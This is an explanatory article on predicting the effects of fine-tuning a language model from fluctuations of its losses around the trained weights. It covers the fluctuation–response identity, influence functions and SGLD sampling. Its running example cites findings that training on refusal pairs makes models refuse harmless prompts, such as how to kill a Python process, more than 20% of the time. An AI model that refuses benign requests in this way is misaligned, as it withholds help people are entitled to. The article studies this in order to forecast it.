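# Predicting the effect of fine-tuning from a trained model's loss fluctuations

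## The forecasting problem and the ideas it needs

Fine-tuning trains an already trained neural network further, on a smaller set of examples chosen to change its behaviour. It often changes more than the developer intended. Suppose a developer has a trained language model and a thousand harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. The developer can safely expect training on these pairs to make the model refuse more harmful requests, but would like to predict other effects before running the training, such as whether the model will start refusing harmless questions or get worse at arithmetic. Researchers have borrowed a method from statistical physics for forecasting these effects. It requires only the model before fine-tuning and many small random changes to its weights.

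Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, tested almost exactly this case. They added 1,000 refusal pairs to 20,000 ordinary instruction examples and fine-tuned three language models on the mix. The two larger models then refused over 90% of harmful prompts, but refusal rates also passed 20% on harmless prompts that sound harmful, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. The two refusal rates rose and fell together during training. Fine-tuning can also have the opposite side effect and weaken refusal. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that this happened in all 21 of its lightweight fine-tuning runs that used Alpaca, a popular set of harmless instructions, across seven chat models.

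Reading the data beforehand helps people only modestly. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) asked machine-learning researchers to predict side effects from fine-tuning datasets, and they were right in 63% of trials, where guessing would have given 50%. A frontier language model reached 86% on the same datasets, but identifying which behaviour will change is a different task from predicting how much it will change.

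The proposal from physics is to disturb the trained weights at random many times, keeping each disturbed copy close to the original and favouring copies that still do well on the old training data. For each copy, we record the loss on the refusal examples, the loss on the old data, and the quantity of interest, such as the probability of refusing a harmless question. If the copies that do better on the refusal examples also tend to refuse harmless questions more, then training on refusals should make the model refuse harmless questions more often, and the strength of the tendency gives the size of the increase. The method requires no retraining. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) set out this framework for neural networks in *Structural Inference*, but they aimed to find out what the parts of a small language model do, and forecasting fine-tuning is a further step.

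### Weights, losses and observables

The weights of a network are the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes. The full list of weights is w, and w* is its value when training stopped. Given an input x and a correct output y, the network assigns y a probability p(y|x,w), and the per-example loss is −log p(y|x,w). The loss is about 0.11 when this probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. In a language model, y is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, so an answer of fifty tokens has fifty losses.

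The training distribution, q, is the source of the examples, with particular proportions of code, news, conversation and so on. L(w) is the average loss over q. A developer has only a finite sample from q, so they approximate L(w) by the average loss over that sample, and this approximation matters for measurement.

An observable is any number one can compute from the weights, such as the loss on a benchmark or the probability of refusing one particular question. "Caution" becomes an observable only once somebody decides how to score it. The method forecasts only observables, so a developer gets no warning about a behaviour they did not think to measure.

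Let q′ be the new data, here the refusal pairs. The data shift h is the fraction of the training distribution that the new data replace, which gives the mixture (1−h)q + hq′. The loss difference ΔL(w) is the average loss on the new data minus the average loss on the old data, both at weights w. The average loss on the mixture is exactly L(w) + hΔL(w). Changing the data a little therefore adds a small multiple of one fixed function to the loss, which is why the physics applies.

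### Why many nearby weights do almost equally well

The loss around a trained network is nearly flat in most directions, rather than rising on every side like a bowl. This shows up in the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Each entry measures how the slope of the loss along one weight changes as another weight moves. The eigenvalues of the Hessian are the curvatures of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions. The loss rises steeply along a direction with a large eigenvalue, and hardly changes for some distance along a direction with an eigenvalue near zero.

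Some of this flatness comes from the network's structure rather than the data. Many networks use a unit called ReLU, which passes positive signals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Doubling all the weights leading into such a unit and halving the weights leading out leaves the function the network computes unchanged. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2026) proves that, in the ReLU networks it treats, symmetry forces many Hessian eigenvalues to be exactly zero for any data distribution and loss function.

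Measurements find far more flatness than that. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) computed every eigenvalue for five small recurrent networks with 4,611 weights each. A standard measure of how many directions share the curvature was about 23. The eigenvalues fell smoothly over nine orders of magnitude, with no clean break between steep and flat, so the number of "flat" directions depends on the cutoff. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) found the same general pattern in a small GPT-style text model, where most eigenvalues lay near zero. These networks are tiny, but the full Hessian of a model with a billion weights would have 10¹⁸ entries, so direct evidence this complete has to come from small ones.

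Flat directions in the loss are a problem for the classical influence function, the older way of making such forecasts. It estimates the effect of one training example from gradients and the inverse of the Hessian, and a matrix with a zero eigenvalue has no inverse. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason to measure how losses vary together across many nearby settings of the weights instead. Much of the signal also comes from flat directions. Along them, the average loss stays nearly constant while the losses on particular examples may rise or fall, so the model can change its answers to some questions.

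### The posterior, and keeping it local

Averaging over nearby weights requires deciding how much each setting counts. The posterior is a probability distribution over weights that favours low training loss. Its density is proportional to exp(−nβL(w)) times a prior, where n is the number of training examples and β is a factor physicists call the inverse temperature. The prior is the weighting given to the settings before seeing any data. When β = 1 and L is computed on the actual sample, this is the ordinary Bayesian posterior.

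Only the product nβ, called the sampling strength here, matters in what follows. If the average losses of two settings differ by 0.1, then, ignoring the prior, the setting with the lower loss is about 20 times as probable as the other at nβ = 30 and about 22,000 times as probable at nβ = 100. Fluctuations therefore shrink as the sampling strength grows.

The full posterior covers every network of the given architecture, including many unrelated to the one the developer trained, and nobody can sample it for a large model. Baker and colleagues therefore used a local posterior. They replaced the prior with a Gaussian centred on the trained weights w*, which multiplies the density by exp(−(γ/2)‖w − w*‖²), so that weights far from w* count for very little. A larger γ concentrates the posterior more tightly around w*.

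Where the loss is roughly quadratic along a direction, with curvature λ, the local posterior has variance 1/(nβλ + γ) in that direction. Baker and colleagues used nβ = 30 and γ = 300 on a transformer with 3 million weights. At those values, the standard deviation is about 0.058 in a perfectly flat direction and about 0.017 in a direction with curvature 100. In any direction with curvature below 10, the Gaussian confines the weights more than the training loss does. A forecast made this way therefore depends partly on choices that have nothing to do with the data. Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that β and γ are part of the definition of the local posterior and that there is not yet a rigorous account of how to choose them.

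### Equilibrium, and a magnet in a weak field

The forecast compares two equilibria. A distribution is in equilibrium when it no longer changes, even if the thing it describes keeps changing.

In a simple model of a magnet, 10,000 atomic spins each point up or down without affecting one another. Heat keeps flipping them, but after long enough the probability of each pattern of spins stops changing. The magnetisation (ups minus downs) then fluctuates around zero with a standard deviation of 100. Switching on a magnetic field that favours "up" eventually moves the average magnetisation to a new value. For a weak field, the shift equals the field strength times the inverse temperature times the variance of the magnetisation *before the field was on*. A magnet with larger fluctuations therefore responds more to the same field at the same temperature, and we can forecast its response by measuring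 those fluctuations before switching the field on.

Baker and colleagues draw the parallel with a network explicitly. The weights correspond to the spins and the loss to the energy. Sampling strength takes the place of inverse temperature, the data shift h that of the field, and the observable that of the magnetisation. The rule for a network, which the next section derives, is

change in the average of φ ≈ −h · nβ · Cov(φ, ΔL),

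where φ is the observable and Cov is the covariance in the posterior for the old data. A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to lie above their averages together, and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. The quantity −Cov(φ, ΔL) is the susceptibility of φ to the new data. Treating the change as proportional to h is linear response, and the exact equality behind it, between the rate of change at h = 0 and a covariance, is the fluctuation–response identity.

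Suppose φ is the probability of refusing a harmless question, nβ is 30 and the covariance is −0.02. Making refusal pairs 5% of the data should then raise that probability by 0.05 × 30 × 0.02 = 0.03, or three percentage points. The forecast can have either sign because the observable and the loss difference are separate quantities. In the simple magnet, the field acts directly on the measured quantity, so the response is always in the direction of the field.

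The result is an average over a distribution of possible models, but the developer will end up with only one of them. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, runs that were identical except for the random seed differed by a median of 5 percentage points in how often they complied with harmful requests, and in one case by 26 points. Even a perfect forecast of the average would leave that much uncertainty about a single run.

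### Three questions to keep apart

Whether the forecast works depends on three things, and it is easy to take evidence about one of them for evidence about another.

The identity is a proven mathematical result about the posterior, so no experiment on a neural network could overturn it. For the same reason, we can't infer anything from the proof about how networks train.

Real fine-tuning may not follow the identity, which compares the posterior for the old data with the posterior for the new mixture. A fine-tuning run starts at w*, follows gradients for a limited number of steps, and may stop well short of equilibrium. Its randomness also comes from the choice of examples at each step, which need not behave like thermal noise. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* disputes that comparison, as its title indicates (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method). The theory also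 takes w* to be a local minimum of the loss, but in practice w* is where training ended and is only roughly a minimum, as Elliott and Murfet (2026) note in their primer on the theory, *Susceptibilities and Patterning*.

The proportional rule can fail when the data change is too large, even if its other assumptions hold, as the magnet shows. When the field times the inverse temperature is 0.1, the rule forecasts a magnetisation of 1,000, and the exact answer is 997. When the field is twenty times stronger, the rule forecasts 20,000, which is impossible with 10,000 spins; the exact answer is about 9,640. For networks, h alone also doesn't determine whether a change is small. Baker and colleagues warn that its scale is arbitrary, since replacing 5% of the data with similar data is a much milder change than replacing 5% with very different data.

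A failed forecast alone does not show which of these was at fault, or whether the covariance was badly measured. Kreer and colleagues consider sampling quality the main limitation of their method.

### Mixing new data in, or training on it alone

The mixture (1−h)q + hq′ with a small h describes continued training on the old data with a little of the new added. In much fine-tuning, the developer instead trains on the new data alone, so h = 1, and the change stays modest, if it does, because the run is short. The identity gives the slope at h = 0, so applying it to a short run at h = 1 requires a separate argument.

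*Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (Bethune, Grangier and colleagues, 2025) found that including as little as 1% pretraining data in the fine-tuning mix prevents the model from forgetting the pretraining set. Going from h = 1 to h = 0.99 is therefore enough to remove a large side effect, and a straight line drawn from h = 0 cannot capture such a sharp change near h = 1. The loss on the new task also may not improve steadily as the share of new data grows. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) held the total number of training steps fixed and found that, for mathematics, code and instruction-following, this loss was lowest when some of the fine-tuning steps still used generic data.

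Mixing can still produce a large change, though. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 whose refusals had been removed, then tested it on harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones in the training data. Before this training, the model refused about 4% of the harmless requests. After training on refusals alone, it refused 100%. When refusals had a weight of 0.2 in the loss and helpful answers to harmless requests had the rest, it refused 71%. The 0.2 weight is not quite h, because the helpful answers were not the data that had produced the model.

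The same caution applies to the 1,000 refusal pairs of Lu and colleagues. They started from base models, which had seen only pretraining text, so all 21,000 fine-tuning examples were new and h was 1. For a model already trained on the 20,000 ordinary examples, adding the refusal pairs would be a data shift of 1/21, just under 5%.

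## Why fluctuations give the first-order response

For a network, the average of an observable φ changes by about −h · nβ · Cov(φ, ΔL). This rule follows from a short calculation that starts from the posterior for the old data and gives the initial rate at which averages change as new data, such as the refusal pairs, replace a small part of the old.

### The derivation

The average loss on the mixture is L(w) + hΔL(w), so after the data shift the posterior has the density

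p_h(w) = exp(−nβ[L(w) + hΔL(w)]) π(w) / Z(h).

Here π(w) is the prior, and Z(h) is the number that makes the density integrate to 1:

Z(h) = ∫ exp(−nβ[L(w) + hΔL(w)]) π(w) dw.

Write ⟨φ⟩_h for the average of φ in this posterior. It equals N(h)/Z(h), where N(h) is the same integral with φ(w) inside it:

N(h) = ∫ φ(w) exp(−nβ[L(w) + hΔL(w)]) π(w) dw.

Now differentiate with respect to h. The shift appears only in the exponent, multiplied by −nβΔL(w), so differentiating either integral brings down a factor of −nβΔL(w). Dividing by Z(h) then turns the integrals back into averages:

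N′(h)/Z(h) = −nβ⟨φΔL⟩_h

Z′(h)/Z(h) = −nβ⟨ΔL⟩_h

By the quotient rule, the derivative of N/Z is N′/Z − (N/Z)(Z′/Z). Substituting gives

d⟨φ⟩_h/dh = −nβ(⟨φΔL⟩_h − ⟨φ⟩_h⟨ΔL⟩_h) = −nβ Cov_h(φ, ΔL),

since the bracket is the definition of a covariance. Setting h = 0 gives the fluctuation–response identity. Its right-hand side involves only the posterior for the old data.

Changing the data multiplies the probability of each setting of the weights by exp(−nβhΔL(w)), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With nβ = 30 and h = 0.05, a disturbed copy whose ΔL is 0.1 below the average counts about 16% more than an average copy. If the copies that count more also refuse harmless questions more often, the average refusal rate rises, even though the copies themselves do not change. Giordano, Broderick and Jordan (2017), in *Covariances, Robustness, and Variational Bayes*, show that reweighting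 samples this way and then differentiating the sample weights gives the same estimate as computing the samples' covariance directly.

The response depends on how much ΔL varies among nearby weights and on whether φ varies with it. Adding a constant to ΔL leaves every covariance unchanged, so new data on which the model does very badly need not produce a large response.

Setting φ = ΔL gives a slope of −nβ Var(ΔL), which is never positive, so mixing in new data never raises the average of the new-data loss minus the old-data loss. The new-data loss on its own usually falls too, but it can rise. Suppose the new data are easier, with a loss of L(w)/2 at every w. Then ΔL = −L/2, and the new-data loss changes at the rate +nβ Var(L)/4. Replacing old examples with easier ones makes the posterior less concentrated on low-loss weights, so both losses rise.

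### What the proof needs

Both averages must come from posteriors of the form above, with the same prior and the same sampling strength. For the local posterior, the Gaussian must therefore stay centred on the old weights w* after the data change. The identity then predicts the behaviour of a model that is still pulled towards w* by a penalty of strength γ, which real fine-tuning lacks unless the developer adds it.

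The observable must also be a function of the weights that does not change with h, such as the loss on a fixed benchmark. The loss on the current training mixture does not qualify because its definition changes with h, which adds the term ⟨ΔL⟩ to its rate of change.

The only step in the calculus that needs care is differentiating inside an integral. Giordano and colleagues justify it by assuming the standard condition that, for all small shifts, the integrands stay below fixed functions with finite integrals. Baker and colleagues instead assume that the weights lie in a closed and bounded region and that all the probabilities are positive.

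The local posterior has no such boundary because its Gaussian extends over all possible weights, but the condition is still mild for a language model. A token's probability is at most 1, so its loss is never negative, and exp(−nβ[L + hΔL]) never exceeds 1 for h between 0 and 1. The Gaussian then keeps the integrals finite as long as φ and the losses do not grow extremely fast with distance from w*. A refusal probability meets this condition on φ because it always lies between 0 and 1.

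The derivation differentiates with respect to h, not the weights, so it needs smoothness only in h. This is guaranteed because h multiplies ΔL in the exponent. As a function of the weights, the loss can have kinks, flat valleys or several separate minima, and it need not be even approximately quadratic. The observable φ can also jump as the weights change. For example, φ can be 1 if the model's most probable reply is a refusal and 0 otherwise.

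### One weight, worked through

Suppose a model has a single weight w, an old-data loss of L = w²/2 and a flat prior, with nβ = 100. The posterior is proportional to exp(−50w²), which is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 0.01, so the weight typically lies about 0.1 from its best value.

Let the new-data loss be (w − 1)²/2, which is lowest at w = 1, and take this loss as the observable φ. Expanding the square gives

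φ = w²/2 − w + 1/2

ΔL = φ − L = 1/2 − w.

When w follows a Gaussian centred on zero, w² and w have zero covariance because the contributions from positive and negative values of w cancel. Cov(φ, ΔL) therefore reduces to the covariance of −w with itself, which is the variance of w, 0.01. The forecast slope is −100 × 0.01 = −1.

Before the shift, the average of φ is (1 + 0.01)/2 = 0.505. The forecast for h = 0.1 is therefore 0.505 − 0.1 = 0.405.

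This model is simple enough to solve exactly. The mixture loss is w²/2 + h(1/2 − w), which equals (w − h)²/2 plus a constant. The posterior after the shift is therefore the same Gaussian, centred on h instead of 0, and the average of φ is ((1 − h)² + 0.01)/2. At h = 0.1 this average is 0.410, so the forecast overstates the fall by about 5%. At h = 0.01 the forecast is 0.49500 and the exact value is 0.49505. A shift ten times smaller gives an error a hundred times smaller, as expected when the leading error is proportional to h².

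The slope in this example does not depend on the sampling strength, nβ. When nβ rises from 100 to 1,000, the variance falls to 0.001 and the covariance becomes ten times smaller, so the slope is still 1,000 × −0.001 = −1. The susceptibility, which is the slope divided by nβ, shrinks from −0.01 to −0.001. Comparing susceptibilities measured at different sampling strengths can therefore mislead, even where the forecasts agree. The slope stays exactly the same here because the loss is quadratic and the prior is flat. In general, it depends on nβ.

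### Dividing the response among examples

A fine-tuning set may contain a few examples that cause most of a side effect. To find them, one can compute a susceptibility for each example z, with loss ℓ_z(w):

χ_z(φ) = −Cov(φ, ℓ_z − L).

This is the susceptibility of φ to a data shift in which copies of z alone replace part of the old data.

The response to any new dataset follows by averaging. A covariance is linear, so the average of Cov(φ, ℓ_z − L) over a set of examples equals the covariance of φ with the average of ℓ_z − L. Over the new data, the average of ℓ_z is the new-data loss, and subtracting L leaves ΔL. Hence

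average of χ_z(φ) over the new data = −Cov(φ, ΔL),

which is the susceptibility of φ to the whole dataset. Over the old data, the average of ℓ_z − L is zero, so the per-example susceptibilities average to zero as well. Old examples with positive values balance those with negative ones.

The one-weight model illustrates this. Let each example be a number z with loss (w − z)²/2, and let half of the old examples be −1 and half +1. Their average loss is w²/2 plus a constant, as before. With the same observable, the susceptibility of an example is χ_z = −0.01z, which averages to zero over the old data. A new dataset in which every example is 1 gives the slope of −1 found above. A dataset with one example at 3 and two at 0 gives the same slope, but the example at 3 accounts for the whole response.

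Suppose the observable is again the probability of refusing a harmless question, and its susceptibility to the 1,000 refusal pairs is 0.02. With nβ = 30 and a data shift of 5%, the forecast was a rise of three percentage points. Suppose also that 900 of the pairs have a susceptibility of 0.01 and the other 100 have 0.11, which averages to 0.02. Dropping those 100 pairs, while keeping refusals at 5% of the mix, would halve the forecast to 1.5 points.

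The developer can test many such selections without drawing new samples of the weights. Once φ and the loss on every candidate example have been recorded for each disturbed copy, each test requires only arithmetic on those numbers. In a language model, the division can go down to single tokens in their contexts, and Baker and colleagues call the result a per-token susceptibility.

Simple averaging leaves out interactions between examples. If two examples have a large effect only in combination, the first-order forecast misses that effect.

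Papers differ in what they hold fixed when they change the weight of an example. The definition above increases the weight of z and slightly decreases the weight of everything else, which is why it subtracts L. Kreer and colleagues increase the weight of one example and leave the others unchanged, so their Bayesian influence function is −Cov(φ, ℓ_z), without subtracting L. The two versions differ by Cov(φ, L), which is the same for every example, so they rank examples in the same order but can give an individual example scores with different signs.

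The distinction matters in practice when a developer adds data rather than replacing it. Adding the 1,000 refusal pairs to the 20,000 old examples shifts the data, but it also raises n by 5%, which tightens the posterior slightly. A forecast based on ΔL alone accounts only for the data shift.

For whole datasets, Baker and colleagues measured the loss difference between the old data and a blend containing 10% new data, so their susceptibilities are a tenth of what the definition here would give.

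The formula also holds exactly for a finite training set of any size. Elliott and Murfet start from the posterior for the actual sample, give each example's loss an adjustable weight, and differentiate the posterior expectation of φ with respect to the weight on example z. The same quotient-rule argument gives −β Cov(φ, ℓ_z), with the covariance now taken in the posterior for that sample.

### The classical influence function as an approximation

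The classical influence function concerns a single best-fitting set of weights rather than a distribution. Let S(w) be the sum of the losses on all the training examples, and let w* be an exact minimum of S. Now give example i a small extra weight ε. The new minimum is where the total gradient vanishes:

∇S(w) + ε∇ℓ_i(w) = 0.

As ε increases from zero, the minimum moves at a rate dw/dε that keeps this equation true. Differentiating at ε = 0 gives

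A · dw/dε + g_i = 0,

where A is the Hessian of S and g_i is the gradient of ℓ_i, both at w*. If A has an inverse, the minimum moves at the rate −A⁻¹g_i. With g_φ for the gradient of the observable, φ changes at the rate

−g_φᵀ A⁻¹ g_i,

which is the classical influence function.

This argument fails when the loss has a flat direction. Suppose a model has two weights, u and v, its loss on the old data is u²/2, and training stopped at u = 0, v = 0. If we add a new example with loss (v − 1)²/2 and weight ε, the minimum of the total loss is at v = 1 for every ε > 0, because the old loss does not depend on v. The solution therefore jumps from v = 0 to v = 1 as soon as ε exceeds zero, so it has no finite rate of change there. Correspondingly, the Hessian of the old loss has a zero eigenvalue in the v direction and so has no inverse.

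The usual repair, called damping, is to add a positive number to every eigenvalue of the Hessian so that none of them is zero. Kreer and colleagues show that the local posterior produces the same repair. Set β = 1, so that the local posterior is proportional to exp(−S(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²), and write δ for w − w*. Near the minimum,

S(w) ≈ S(w*) + ½ δᵀAδ.

The exponent is then −½ δᵀ(A + γI)δ plus a constant, where I is the identity matrix. This describes a Gaussian whose covariance matrix is (A + γI)⁻¹. If φ and ℓ_i are also roughly linear in δ over the region that the Gaussian covers, then

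−Cov(φ, ℓ_i) ≈ −g_φᵀ (A + γI)⁻¹ g_i.

The right-hand side is the damped classical influence function, with γ as the damping.

For other values of β, the matrix A becomes nβ times the Hessian of the average loss. After dividing through by nβ, the damping on the scale of the average loss is γ/(nβ). With the values that Baker and colleagues used, γ = 300 and nβ = 30, that is 10. The response to a data shift then adds up contributions from all the perpendicular directions, and each is proportional to a factor that depends on the curvature λ:

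| Curvature λ | Classical factor, 1/λ | Damped factor, 1/(λ + 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.10 |
| 0 | undefined | 0.10 |

The damping γ hardly matters in steep directions, but it almost entirely determines the predicted response in nearly flat ones, where halving γ would nearly double their contribution. The learning rate and the number of steps limit how far a short fine-tuning run moves in those flat directions, and the identity does not imply that this limit matches the one γ imposes.

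The flat directions that cause this trouble are those where the old-data loss is flat but φ and the new-data loss both slope. Other flat directions are harmless. For example, the weights around a ReLU unit can be rescaled in a way that leaves the network's function unchanged. This changes neither the losses nor any observable computed from the network's outputs, so the direction adds nothing to the approximate covariance for any value of γ.

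The number of equally good weight settings that make different predictions depends partly on how well the network can fit the data. Elliott and Murfet note that if a network can reproduce the true data distribution exactly, all the weights that achieve the lowest possible loss make the same predictions. This holds only for the kinds of input in the old data. If a model was never trained on a certain kind of request, many equally good settings may give different answers to it, and fine-tuning data often consist of such requests.

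The damped formula is only the leading term of the covariance. Kreer and colleagues also compute the next term, which involves the second derivatives of φ and ℓ_i. They stress that the Gaussian approximation behind the expansion fails for deep networks. The covariance itself doesn't depend on that approximation.

The classical influence function and the covariance can give very different forecasts for an observable that jumps. In the one-weight model, let φ be 1 when w exceeds 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The gradient of φ is zero at w* = 0, so the classical influence function forecasts no change. In the posterior, w exceeds 0.1 with probability 0.159, and the covariance gives a slope of about 2.4. For h = 0.01, the forecast probability is therefore 0.183, close to the exact value of 0.184. Whether a model refuses a given question is also an observable that jumps, if the model always picks its most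 probable reply.

### Earlier forms of the identity

The identity is much older than its use on neural networks. Elliott and Murfet take the physical version from Ryogo Kubo's 1966 review article, *The Fluctuation-Dissipation Theorem*. Physicists often state the theorem in a time-dependent form, which Zou and Huang (2023) set out in *Introduction to dynamical mean-field theory of randomly connected neural networks*. When a system in equilibrium gets a slight push at one moment, its response at a later moment depends on how quickly its natural fluctuations lose their correlation between those two times. If the push continues until the correlation has died away, the total response per unit of push is the variance divided by the temperature, which is the static rule for the magnet. The network identity corresponds to this static rule, so it gives the new equilibrium but not how long the system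 takes to reach it.

Statisticians reached the same formula by studying how much the conclusions of a Bayesian analysis change under a slightly different prior or model. Paul Gustafson studied this in *Local Sensitivity of Posterior Expectations* (1996). According to Elliott and Murfet, his measure of how a posterior average responds to extra weight on one observation is the per-example formula for a finite dataset. Giordano and colleagues credit versions of the result to several other statisticians too, the earliest being Persi Diaconis and David Freedman in 1986.

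Giordano and colleagues used the identity in the opposite direction, to get covariances from responses. They worked with variational Bayes, a fast method that replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution and often gets averages right but variances wrong. They calculated how the averages responded to slight changes in the model. In their experiments, the covariances they obtained this way closely matched those from slow, thorough sampling. For a trained network, it is easier to get responses from covariances, since retraining to observe a response takes more compute than sampling nearby weights.

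The mathematics needed little change for networks. Baker and colleagues stated the identity for any smooth change in the data distribution, and allowed observables confined to one part of a network, such as a single attention head. Kreer and colleagues applied it to individual training examples, using a local posterior that Edmund Lau and colleagues had introduced to measure the complexity of trained models. They also point out that w* need not be a minimum, so one can compute the covariance partway through training, when the gradient of the loss is not yet zero and the classical derivation does not apply.

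## How the fluctuations are measured

To make a forecast, researchers need a covariance over nearby weights, which they estimate by sampling weights from the local posterior. They cannot do this exactly for a large network, so they use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with random noise added at every step.

### The algorithm

Kreer and colleagues start at the trained weights w* and repeat the update

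w_{t+1} = w_t − (ε/2)[nβ g_t + γ(w_t − w*)] + √ε η_t.

Here g_t is the gradient of the average loss on a small random batch of m training examples, ε is the step size, and η_t is a vector of independent standard normal numbers, drawn anew at each step. The gradient term moves the weights towards lower loss, the γ term pulls them back towards w*, and the noise stops them from settling at one point. When ε is small, the fraction of time the weights spend in each region is close to that region's probability under the local posterior.

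At each draw, the algorithm computes the loss on every training example and every test example of interest. This produces a table with a row for each example and a column for each draw. To get the covariance of two rows, one subtracts each row's mean, multiplies the rows entry by entry, adds the products and divides by the number of draws minus one. The influence is minus this covariance. (The pseudocode that Kreer and colleagues published leaves out the minus sign in its last line.)

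For the refusal example, the developer needs only two rows, one for the probability of refusing a harmless question and one for the loss difference ΔL. Kreer and colleagues often report correlations instead of covariances, because a few examples with highly variable losses can dominate the covariances. Correlations are easier to compare across examples, but they discard the scale needed for a forecast in percentage points.

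### The settings, and which ones change the forecast

A chain is one run of the algorithm from w*. Several independent chains cover more of the posterior than one. Burn-in is the number of early draws to discard, because a chain that has just left w* has not yet spread out. Kreer and colleagues used quite different settings in different experiments:

| Experiment | Batch size m | Chains × draws | Burn-in | ε | nβ | γ | γ/(nβ) |
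|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, ImageNet | 256 | 15 × 1,000 | 10 | 10⁻⁴ | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Language model, 2.8 billion weights | 64 | 5 × 1,000 | 100 | 8×10⁻⁷ | 2,000 | 7,000 | 3.5 |
| Speed comparison, language models | 32 | 4 × 500 | 0 | 5×10⁻⁶ | 30 | 300 | 10 |
| Retraining test, small image classifier | 1,024 | 4 × 100 | 0 | 10⁻⁵ | 200 | 10,000 | 50 |
| Retraining test, small language model | 128 | 4 × 300 | 150 | 2×10⁻⁶ | 800 | 50,000 | 62.5 |

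The step size, batch size, burn-in and numbers of chains and draws affect only how well the samples represent the posterior. With small enough steps and long enough chains, their effect disappears. The sampling strength nβ and the pull γ define the posterior itself, so changing them changes the measured fluctuations even when the sampling is accurate.

The difference can be large, because the ratio in the last column of the table acts as the damping. If we applied the first two rows to the same model, the predicted response in a perfectly flat direction would be about 29 times as large with the second row as with the first. In a direction with curvature 1,000, the two predictions would differ by about 10%.

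Even with γ/(nβ) fixed, nβ determines how far the weights spread, and so whether the covariance reflects broad or fine features of the loss. Kreer and colleagues found that their method and a classical influence estimate gave opposite signs for the effect of orange images on a classifier's loss for a lemon. They suggest that both could be right at different scales, because orange images may help the model recognise fruit in general but make it worse at telling one fruit from another. They have not tested this by varying nβ, but if they are right, the choice of nβ could determine whether a forecast is of improvement or deterioration.

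Kreer and colleagues tune nβ as a single quantity because the effective amount of data in ordinary training is not obviously equal to the size of the training set. For the small image classifier, they tried values of nβ from 100 to 3,000 and of γ from 1,000 to 100,000. With a burn-in of 100, agreement with retraining stayed stable as long as the loss along the chain levelled off. But their score compares rankings, so it would be just as high if every forecast were ten times too large. In the small language model, the score depended on the settings, and even the best ones they found did worse than the classical estimate.

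The choice of which weights can move also changes what is measured. In their language-model experiments, Kreer and colleagues moved only the attention weights, which control how the model combines information from different tokens. The exceptions were the speed comparison and one other case, where they also moved the weights of the layers between the attention layers. A covariance from a chain that moves only the attention weights predicts the response of a model whose other weights stay frozen, whereas ordinary fine-tuning usually changes all the weights.

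### Too few draws

Even if two losses are unrelated, a finite set of draws will usually show some correlation between them. With 400 independent draws, the typical size of this accidental correlation is 1/√400, or 0.05. Among 10,000 training examples with no effect on φ, roughly 450 would show correlations beyond ±0.1. A search for the few examples that cause a side effect will therefore also pick out many unrelated ones, unless the real effects are strong or there are many draws.

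Successive draws are also close together, so 400 draws from a chain contain less information than 400 independent ones. To reduce this problem, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) took 30 steps between recorded draws in *Patterning in Practice*, where they worked with a reward model, which scores a language model's answers to guide its training. Spacing the draws also saves computation, since recording the losses on a large dataset usually takes far more of it than another step does.

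Running several independent chains makes it possible to estimate the remaining random error. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes a sensible procedure, which is to discard a burn-in period, record losses on a fixed evaluation set drawn separately from the data that drive the sampler, and compute the standard error across chains. This standard error doesn't include errors that all the chains share. For example, if every chain starts at w* and stops too early, the standard error can be small even though the estimate is wrong.

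In theory, per-example susceptibilities should average to zero over the old data, which provides another check. Wang and colleagues found an average that was not quite zero because they used the loss on small batches instead of the exact average over the dataset. The training weights they derived from the susceptibilities averaged 0.966 instead of 1, which they corrected by rescaling.

### Step size and flat directions

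A single direction with curvature λ shows what the step size does. Let a = nβλ + γ, so that the correct variance is 1/a. Ignoring the randomness of the batches, each update multiplies the distance from w* by 1 − εa/2 and adds noise of variance ε. The variance V stops changing when

V = (1 − εa/2)²V + ε, which gives V = (1/a) · 1/(1 − εa/4).

The second factor is an error that remains however long the chain runs. At the speed-comparison settings, it increases the variance by 0.4% when the curvature is 100 and by 60% when the curvature is 10,000. Above a curvature of about 26,700, the chain diverges. The random choice of batches adds further variance.

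A smaller step reduces this bias but slows the chain down. The starting point stops mattering after about 2/(εa) steps. In a perfectly flat direction a equals γ, so this is about 1,300 steps at the speed-comparison settings, but each chain had only 500 draws and no burn-in. Plain SGLD with one step per draw would reach 53% of the correct variance by the end of such a chain and average about 30% over its whole length, so the flat directions would contribute less than a third of what they should to the forecast. In both retraining tests γ was much larger, so the same calculation gives 20 steps, well within the length of the chains.

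A single step size therefore has to be small enough for the steepest directions and large enough for the flattest. The variant RMSProp-SGLD reduces this problem by giving each weight its own step size, which is smaller where recent gradients have been large. Kreer and colleagues report that such variants give better results over a wider range of settings. The figures above are for plain SGLD and would change with RMSProp-SGLD.

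Existing theory does not guarantee that either version converges on a real network. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) explains that the usual proofs assume the gradient grows no faster than in proportion to distance. This assumption fails even for deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several matrices in turn. With N layers, the squared-error loss is a polynomial of degree 2N in the weights, so with two layers the gradient can grow as the cube of the distance. A chain that moves far enough out then overshoots the minimum, lands farther away on the other side, and overshoots by more the next time. The pull towards w* grows only in proportion to distance, so it does not rule this out.

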